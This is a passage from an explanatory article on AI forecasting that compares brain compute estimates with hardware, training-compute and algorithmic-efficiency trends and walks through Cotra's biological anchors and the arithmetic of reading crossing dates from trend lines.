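The level of detail explains much of the gap. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, to simulate 1.73 billion much simpler neurons with 10.4 trillion randomly connected synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. At the K computer's Linpack speed of about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, that is 2.4 million FLOP per synapse for each simulated second. The mouse cortex simulation took about 540 million, more than 200 times as much.

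Both figures count the machine's capacity, including the time processors spent waiting for data, and neither simulation reproduced any mouse behaviour. They reflect the computing power one particular program needs to reproduce the details its designers chose to include, whether or not those details affect behaviour, whereas an estimate for a brain only has to cover the computing needed for the animal's tasks.

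Treating the computing power used to simulate a brain as the brain's own computing power leads to implausible results. Scaling the Fugaku figure to a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses gives 5 × 10²² FLOP/s, about eight times the maximum that the brain's energy use allows if each FLOP erases at least one bit.

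## Drawing the trend line and reading a date from it

The predicted date when machines match a brain depends as much on the trend line drawn through the machines as on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Forecasters have extended trends in which computing power doubles every two years and trends in which it grows more than tenfold a year, so two people who use the same brain estimate can predict dates decades apart.

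### Computing power per dollar

Moravec found that the computing power $1,000 would buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980 it rose a millionfold, doubling every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be 12 months in the late 1990s.

This trend is broader than Moore's law, although people often call it that. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. More components usually meant cheaper and faster computing, but Moravec's line starts with mechanical calculators, more than half a century before the first chip.

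The date depends heavily on which of Moravec's doubling rates one extends. By his account, AI programs typically ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998. His estimate for the human brain, 100 million MIPS, was 200,000 times as high, or 17.6 doublings away. The trend line reaches that level in 2016 if each doubling takes 12 months, in 2024 if it takes 18 months, and in 2033 if it takes two years.

On Kurzweil's curve, the growth rate rises over time. His formula implies that computing power per dollar doubled every 4.1 years in 1900, every 2.2 years in 1950 and about every 14 months in 2000, and that it would be growing 2.2-fold a year by 2025. Yee's redrawn chart isn't independent evidence that the growth rate is rising, since all but one of its points come from Kurzweil's 1999 book.

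Recent measurements are closer to a straight line. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives almost the same rate, about 1.5 times a year, as the average for computing hardware over six decades. The comparison with Kurzweil isn't exact, because Epoch AI tracks AI processors and he plotted whole computers, but the current rate is well below what his curve requires.

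### Training compute

The trend line for training compute steepens sharply around 2010. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before then and about every six months afterwards. The price of computing halves roughly every 20 months, so early developers were probably spending similar amounts on each system. After 2010, neural networks with many layers began to benefit from larger training runs, and developers spent more on them.

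Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, which is a factor of 8.2 a year over six years. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

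Most of this growth comes from money. Epoch AI also finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, the result is

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times a year,

which agrees with the measured growth. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of it.

Most of the points on this line are outsiders' estimates. Kaplan wrote in his December 2026 post that public estimates of the Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the line sits too high but its slope is correct. If that factor has grown over the years, the slope is also too steep.

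### Measuring algorithmic progress

Raw training compute leaves out improvements in method. Researchers measure these by choosing a fixed level of performance and finding how much less computation each new method needs to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1% of test images. They trained later networks until each matched that accuracy, and counted the FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass, so it was 44 times as efficient. Over seven years, that is

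44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7 times a year.

Even this simple experiment involves choices that affect the result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the networks' learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training, fall smoothly instead of in steps. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

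Another method is to fit a statistical model to many published results and separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that better methods doubled effective compute every nine months, multiplying it by 2.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 3.6 to 25.4 months, or annual growth of 10.4 to 1.4 times. The often-repeated lower bound of 1.4 matches the slow end of this interval, not the study's best estimate.

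For language models, an influential 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated a doubling every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year. Ho and other researchers then tried a different method in 2025. Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then assumed that

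capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. To find k, they used three families of Llama models from Meta. Models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

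exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The weak point is k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a yearly gain of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues report an overall range of 1 to 50. Their central estimate rises to 9 when they follow the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16× to 60× per year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. It therefore measures how quickly other developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. That can be much faster than progress at the frontier, especially if the first model to reach the level used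 compute wastefully. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which have a reputation for this, strongly affect the result.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of efficiency gains and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate he considered most relevant was for running a model, not training it. The computation needed for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions had been falling 3.2-fold a year. Gains in running efficiency are also more relevant to comparisons with a brain estimate, which is a running speed.

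| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | to 2022 | Image classifiers, statistical fit | 2.5 (1.4 to 10) |
| Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | Most capable language models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | Most efficient language models | 9 (3 to 40) |
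| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 |
| Tadepalli | pooled | Running and training | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) |

### Does progress depend on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 study reported for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, undid improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7, which is too high because some improvements overlap.

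A gain of 7.9 is far smaller than 22,000, and most of the difference seems to come from scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over the LSTM when both have more compute. In the experiments, it needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of large runs in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives about 3,400, or a 2.1-fold gain per year.

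The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. But if the pattern is right, a decade of better algorithms gave a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware that doubles every two years over the same period.

The rate therefore also depends on the method used as the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient variant of the design. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. A fast rate measured against an old method therefore doesn't guarantee progress over current ones.

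A deeper problem with treating all unexplained improvement as algorithmic progress, as economists attribute unexplained growth to technology, is that the gains from better algorithms may depend on compute. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality A by training compute T to get capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme case in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until compute grows. If real progress is even partly like this, algorithmic progress will slow when growth in compute slows.

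Researchers also disagree about how much of recent progress came from algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. Kaplan's post says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

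The conflict is partly about definitions. The first analysis counts a company's private methods separately, and finds that they can change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold. Kaplan works at one of those companies, so he can see methods and compute figures that outsiders have to estimate. If outsiders overestimate the compute used for recent models, they will credit compute with gains that came from algorithms.

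Kaplan's figures also show that studies of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, can miss improvements in AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137. o3's higher score came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A study that measures only pretraining loss, as Gundlach's does, would miss almost all the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

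### Effective compute

Effective compute multiplies the growth in training compute by the gain from algorithms. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest runs grew 300,000-fold and image classifiers became about 25 times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown therefore estimated that effective compute had grown

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million-fold.

Raw training compute currently grows 5-fold a year. Effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress, grows 8.5-fold a year using Hernandez and Brown's rate for that progress, 12.5-fold using Tadepalli's, and 30-fold using the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI* puts tenfold a year at the lower end of published estimates.

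Anyone who extends this line has to state the requirement in the same units. If effective compute is measured relative to 2020, the requirement must be the compute needed with 2020 algorithms. A requirement that already assumes better algorithms would count algorithmic progress twice.

### Calculating the crossing date

For steady growth, the wait is

years to crossing = log(required ÷ current) ÷ log(yearly growth).

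Any base of logarithm works if both logs use it. Suppose the largest training run takes 10²⁷ FLOP and a human-level system needs 10³⁰. With growth of 5 times a year, the wait is

3 ÷ 0.699 ≈ 4.3 years.

A thousandfold increase in computing power would take 5.0 years at growth of 4 times a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, and 3.9 years at 6 times a year, the high end. If developers stopped increasing their budgets and gained only from cheaper chips, computing power would grow 1.49 times a year, and the same increase would take 17 years.

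If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 100, the numerator changes by 2 in base-10 logs, so the date moves by 2 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth) years, however far away it originally was.

| Line | Growth per year | Delay from a hundredfold higher requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year doubling | 1.41 | 13.3 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 11.5 years |
| 12-month doubling | 2 | 6.6 years |
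| Frontier training compute, since 2020 | 5 | 2.9 years |
| Effective compute, low estimate | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Effective compute with Tadepalli's rate | 12.5 | 1.8 years |

A hundredfold error in the brain estimate directly shifts the date read from a chart of running speeds. It has the same effect on a chart of training compute if the author calculates the training requirement from the brain estimate. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans 27 years if computing power doubles every two years, but less than six if it grows fivefold each year.

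When growth is fast, arguments about synapses and spikes matter less to the date, and whether the growth will last matters more. In the earlier example, current compute had to grow 1,000-fold to reach the requirement. If it grows 5 times a year for four years and 1.49 times a year after that, the gap shrinks to a factor of 1.6 by the end of the fourth year, and the crossing comes after 5.2 years. If the true requirement is a hundred times higher, a factor of 160 remains after four years, and the crossing takes 16.7 years. The hundredfold error therefore delays the crossing by 11.5 years, compared with 2.9 years if growth had stayed at 5 times a year.

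Errors in the growth rate also matter more the further the trend line is extended. Fourfold annual growth instead of sixfold delays a tenfold increase by less than five months, but a billionfold increase by more than three years.

### Errors in fitting the line

Some charts plot only record machines. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. A record never falls, and each new one comes from whichever company made the most extreme investment, so a line through the records is a poor guide to typical developers.

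A trend line based on only a few records is also unstable. The current record holder, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time will be about 11 months.

The starting year can change the slope just as much. AI chip performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so a line that starts in mid-2024 is much steeper than one that starts in 2023. The amount of computing power sold grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since, so for that measure an earlier start gives a steeper line. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

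Training compute gives a larger example. From 2012 to 2018 it grew by a factor of 8.2 a year. A forecaster who extended that rate from 2020 to 2026 would overshoot a line growing by a factor of 5 a year by 19 times, despite having six years of data and making no arithmetical error.

Bends in the trend line are harder to interpret. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues show that a forecast made that September by extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the next year's progress.

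But random variation can also look like a bend. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data in which progress was steady, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even a real bend isn't a reason to expect another. The shift to reasoning models may have been a single improvement that raised the growth rate for a few years.

Kurzweil treated the upward bend as a law and assumed that growth would keep accelerating. His curve reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one human brain, in 2023. A straight line with the same value and slope in 2000 reaches it in 2026, only three years later. For ten billion human brains, or 10²⁶ calculations per second, the dates are 2049 and 2066, a difference of 17 years.

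### Money, chips and power

Warnings that computing would stop improving have a poor record. Moravec recalls that experienced engineers wrote in the mid-1970s that progress would soon end because details on chips were approaching three micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Chips were also getting hotter, and radiation was corrupting small memory cells. The industry solved these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec expected the same outcome.

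His argument is a good reason to doubt any particular date for the end of hardware progress, but it doesn't show that progress can continue with the same effort. Hernandez and Brown cite economists who found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

It is also a weaker defence of the training-compute line, which depends mostly on rising budgets. The chip count, duration and rental prices that Infobae gave imply that GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.5 billion to $1 billion to train. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion in 2026, they would reach $150 billion in 2030 and more than $1 trillion in 2032. Epoch AI estimates the world's total capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year now. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed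 the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further increases would require borrowing, new investors or much higher income.

Chip supply may limit the growth of training compute before money does. OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world total because they still use only part of it. Once they use most of it, they can't grow faster than chip production allows. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, a hundredfold increase would take 5.0 years instead of 2.9.

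Developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, but expects runs of more than about nine months to make little economic sense. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake a run that has been going for a year. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. GPT-6 Astra reportedly trained for only 90 to 120 days, so at least one leading developer could still train for two or three times as long before reaching nine months.

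Electricity is less flexible because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's consumption. Much of the capacity that will exist in 2028 must be under construction soon, which gives forecasters some warning.

Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue through 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that growth of 5 times a year until then would allow training runs with about 3,000 times as much compute, which equals five years of growth at that rate. Anyone who uses this rate to forecast beyond 2030 also has to explain where the money, chips and electricity will come from.

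### How people misread logarithmic charts

Training in science doesn't reliably protect readers from misreading logarithmic charts. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018), Duncan Menge and colleagues ran a survey that 623 members of the Ecological Society of America completed. Each saw graphs with either two ordinary axes or two logarithmic ones. On the researchers' overall measure, 93% interpreted the ordinary graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic graphs. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%.

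Those graphs were most like Moravec's chart of speed against memory, which also has two logarithmic axes. A second experiment used graphs more like a chart with a crossing date. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of deaths over time, with either an ordinary or a logarithmic vertical axis, and asked which of two weeks had more deaths. About 84% of those with the ordinary graph answered correctly, but only 41% of those with the logarithmic one did. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions and had different views on policy.

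The effect on opinions may not be general. Semra Sevi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Canada the same year and found that the scale did not affect support for confinement measures. The result on comprehension is more relevant to AI charts, because readers of those charts also have to compare increases at different heights.

Readers can also misjudge how close machines are to a brain. Suppose a chart puts an insect at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and a human at 10¹⁵, and a computer is three-quarters of the way up from the insect to the human. The computer has only 5.6% of the human's computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, covering the remaining quarter will take more than eight years. Printing the values beside the points would make this easier to see.

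## Estimating the computation needed to train a human-level system

A computer can be fast enough to run a human-level system but far too small to train one. A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s meets Carlsmith's brain estimate, so with the right software it could work at roughly human speed. Moravec and Kurzweil left most of the work of creating that software to programmers, but today's developers mostly do it by training. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write.

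Training a system takes far more computation than running it for a while. One of the estimates below is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which would take a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine almost a trillion years. Forecasting when developers can build a human-level system therefore requires estimating the total FLOP needed to train it and comparing that with the largest training run anyone can afford.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the FLOP needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms of 2020, given a few years to design the training run. Transformative AI is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs a little from a human-level system. Cotra had in mind either a system that could replace workers across much of the economy or an automated scientist, and thought both would have to learn new skills about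 as efficiently as people do.

Nobody had trained a human-level system, so Cotra used six biological anchors to estimate the computation needed. The lowest is the computation one person's brain performs by age 32, and the highest is the computation performed by the brains of all animals since neurons first evolved.

### One human lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Suppose a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach their most productive age, and that their brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s throughout. The total is

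10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra thought this was much too low for a machine and multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason was that AI systems need far more experience than people. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, had about 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Evolution may also give babies useful knowledge that a machine has to learn, such as what a face looks like.

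Cotra's other reason came from comparing technology with nature. Her adviser Paul Christiano had found that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. A lifetime of learning is more like making a brain than running one.

The multiplication gives 10²⁷ FLOP for the lifetime anchor, but Cotra's final median is 10²⁸ because she adjusted for market incentives. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, so if that much computation could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it. Cotra therefore ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

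### Brain-sized neural networks and horizon length

Cotra gave most of the weight to three anchors that estimate the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She assumed that the network would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, in case human designs are less efficient than nature's. She estimated from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses.

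Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra's central estimate, based on existing networks, is 1,700 × P^0.8 examples for a network with P parameters. The computation needed for each example depends on the task's horizon length, which is how much experience the system needs to process before its performance shows whether a change to it helped. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, while one learning to run a company might not get it for years.

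Cotra measured horizon length in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second, which for a language model is three or four words. With F for the FLOP per subjective second and H for the horizon length,

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8.

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium horizons from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and long horizons from 12 days to 32 years. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

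For the medium range, the number of examples is

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴,

or about two per parameter. Each example lasts 8.8 hours, which is 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so the training requirement is

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of the product of the central values. The two can differ because she combined full probability distributions for the inputs. The difference matters little because the medium horizon range alone spans a factor of 1,000.

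### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor keeps the same running speed and assumes horizons of one to 32 years, but replaces the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution selected among compact genomes that guide brain growth rather than setting each synapse separately, and researchers might be able to do something similar. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

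Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact system, since it would need over a million times fewer parameters than an ordinary network of the same speed. She also tested the assumption that 750 million parameters could specify a good learner. Mouse genomes are about as long as human ones, and by her figures, if the assumption held, a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person would have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn this way, with little success. Cotra found the anchor more plausible as an estimate of how many long-horizon examples an ordinary network would need.

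The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm, which she put at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The period is rounded down. Cotra gives it as about 600 million years (1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds) in one place and a billion years (3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds) in another, so the total could be two or three times higher.

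Leaving out larger animals could matter more. By Cotra's figures, today's human population performs 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but humans have become numerous only recently in evolutionary terms. Insects have existed for much longer. Scaling by synapses gives a honeybee 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so 10¹⁵ insects with bee-sized brains would equal all the nematodes. There are more ants than that, although their brains are smaller. The evolution anchor might therefore be too low by a factor of ten or more, even as a count of brain activity alone.

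*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, much higher than the 10⁴¹ in Cotra's report. Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, did get 10⁴⁵, but by a different method based on energy from the Sun.

### Weighing the anchors

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Multiple of a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
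|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 10,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 30 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 100 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 100 trillion |
| None of these is enough | — | 10% | — |

These values come from Cotra's July 2020 report. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI swaps the weights for short and long horizons and gives slightly different medians, including 10³² for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones. Other accounts have repeated those figures.

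The weights are Cotra's judgments. She considered the long-horizon anchor a cautious default because it assumes an ordinary network, ordinary data needs and no shortcuts. She thought there was an 80% chance that it, or an approach needing less computation, would work. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she expected researchers to find some shortcuts.

Her 10% for "none of these" covers the possibility that training would need more computation than the evolution anchor allows. She could understand someone choosing 25%, but not 50%. She argued that AlphaStar used less computation than all animal brains perform in one second, so if machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

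### From a requirement to a date near 2050

The anchors that require less computation than the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 35%, and including the medium-horizon anchor raises the total to 65%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a training run of that size would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output.

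Cotra expected three trends to close the gap between the computation required and the computation available. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed a halving every two years and a limit of a thousandfold improvement.

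A simplified version of her forecast shows how the trends combine. If algorithms improve at full speed until they reach the limit, the medium-horizon requirement falls to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2040. By 2044 the United States economy, growing by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, reaches about $43 trillion, so the largest run can cost $430 billion. A dollar then buys

10¹⁷ × 2^(24 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

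and the whole budget buys 3.3 × 10³¹, just enough.

Cotra's full model gives a later date, partly because it puts 35% of its weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors and the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough. The computation required also takes longer to fall if algorithms improve more slowly as they approach the limit, which seems realistic.

For each year, the model calculates the probability that each anchor's requirement is affordable, multiplies it by the anchor's weight and adds up the results. Epoch AI's summary gives the totals as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. It can't rise above 90% this century because she assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive before 2100 if none of the anchors was enough.

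### Training runs of late 2026 on the same scale

GPT-6 Astra reportedly took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That is a thousand times the computation a human brain performs by age 32, but only a tenth of the lifetime anchor's final median and a ten-thousandth of the short-horizon anchor's.

Cotra's requirements assume 2020 algorithms, so a fairer comparison uses the run's effective compute, which depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress:

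| Algorithmic gain per year | Gain over six years | Effective compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (Cotra's two-year halving) | 8 | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 2.5 (Tadepalli's pooled estimate) | 240 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 6 (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 47,000 | 5 × 10³¹ |

In the first row, the run is just below the lifetime anchor's median. In the second, it is well above that median but a factor of 40 below the short-horizon one. In the third, it is a factor of five above the short-horizon median and a factor of 600 below the medium-horizon one. The full range from Ho and colleagues would put the run from 10²⁷ to more than 10³⁷ FLOP, so Cotra's scale is hard to use six years later, even when the raw compute is known to within a factor of two.

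Passing an anchor's median means only that, if the anchor is the right one, that amount of computation has a 50% chance of being enough.

### Is horizon length just a guess?

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Nobody had measured it for a transformative task, and increasing it from 32 seconds to one year multiplies the training requirement by a million.

Her case for long horizons starts with how slowly neural networks learn. The standard training method makes a small adjustment after each batch of examples, and networks need far more practice than people do. Researchers might get around this by training a model to be a good learner, an approach called meta-learning. But comparing how well two models learn a profession might require letting both study it for months. Evolution involved a similar delay, since natural selection acted on an animal's ability to learn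 only through its survival and reproduction. Generations probably lasted months or years for most of the relevant period.

Researchers may be able to shorten the wait for feedback. People can reward an action that is likely to help later, as a parent praises a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long plans. Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones without extra training, as the rules of addition do. OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a team video game whose matches last about 20 minutes, became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes. Its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

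A real training run would mix several horizons, and the average can be long even if most examples are short. If one example in a hundred takes a year, the average is at least 3.7 days. Cotra also tried a model with horizons from one second to 32 years, each ten times the last. A fixed share of the examples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. Nobody knows what the share should be, and lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the average from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000.

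Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, published a plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, in 2021. He reported that technical reviewers found this part of the model the most contentious. Some of them thought even the most important tasks would need only short horizons, and Karnofsky agreed that Cotra's treatment leaned towards requirements that were too high.

Astral Codex Ten replies that the choice hardly affects the final date, because the high and low anchors cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same answer. They cancel only because Cotra put weight on both sides of that anchor. Someone convinced that short horizons are enough should lower the requirement by a factor of 3,000, or raise it by the same factor if convinced that long ones are necessary.

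Astral Codex Ten also compares Cotra's horizons with results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Task length is different from training horizon, because a model that can complete a task that takes a person a day may still have a very short training horizon if it got feedback on every token. If models trained mostly on short horizons succeed at long tasks, that would favour Cotra's anchors that require less computation.

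### Does the evolution anchor leave out the environment?

The evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, including weather, food, predators and rivals. Anyone repeating evolution on a computer would have to simulate that environment too. Ahuja and Schmidt collected this and other objections in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), along with the size of the correction each implied.

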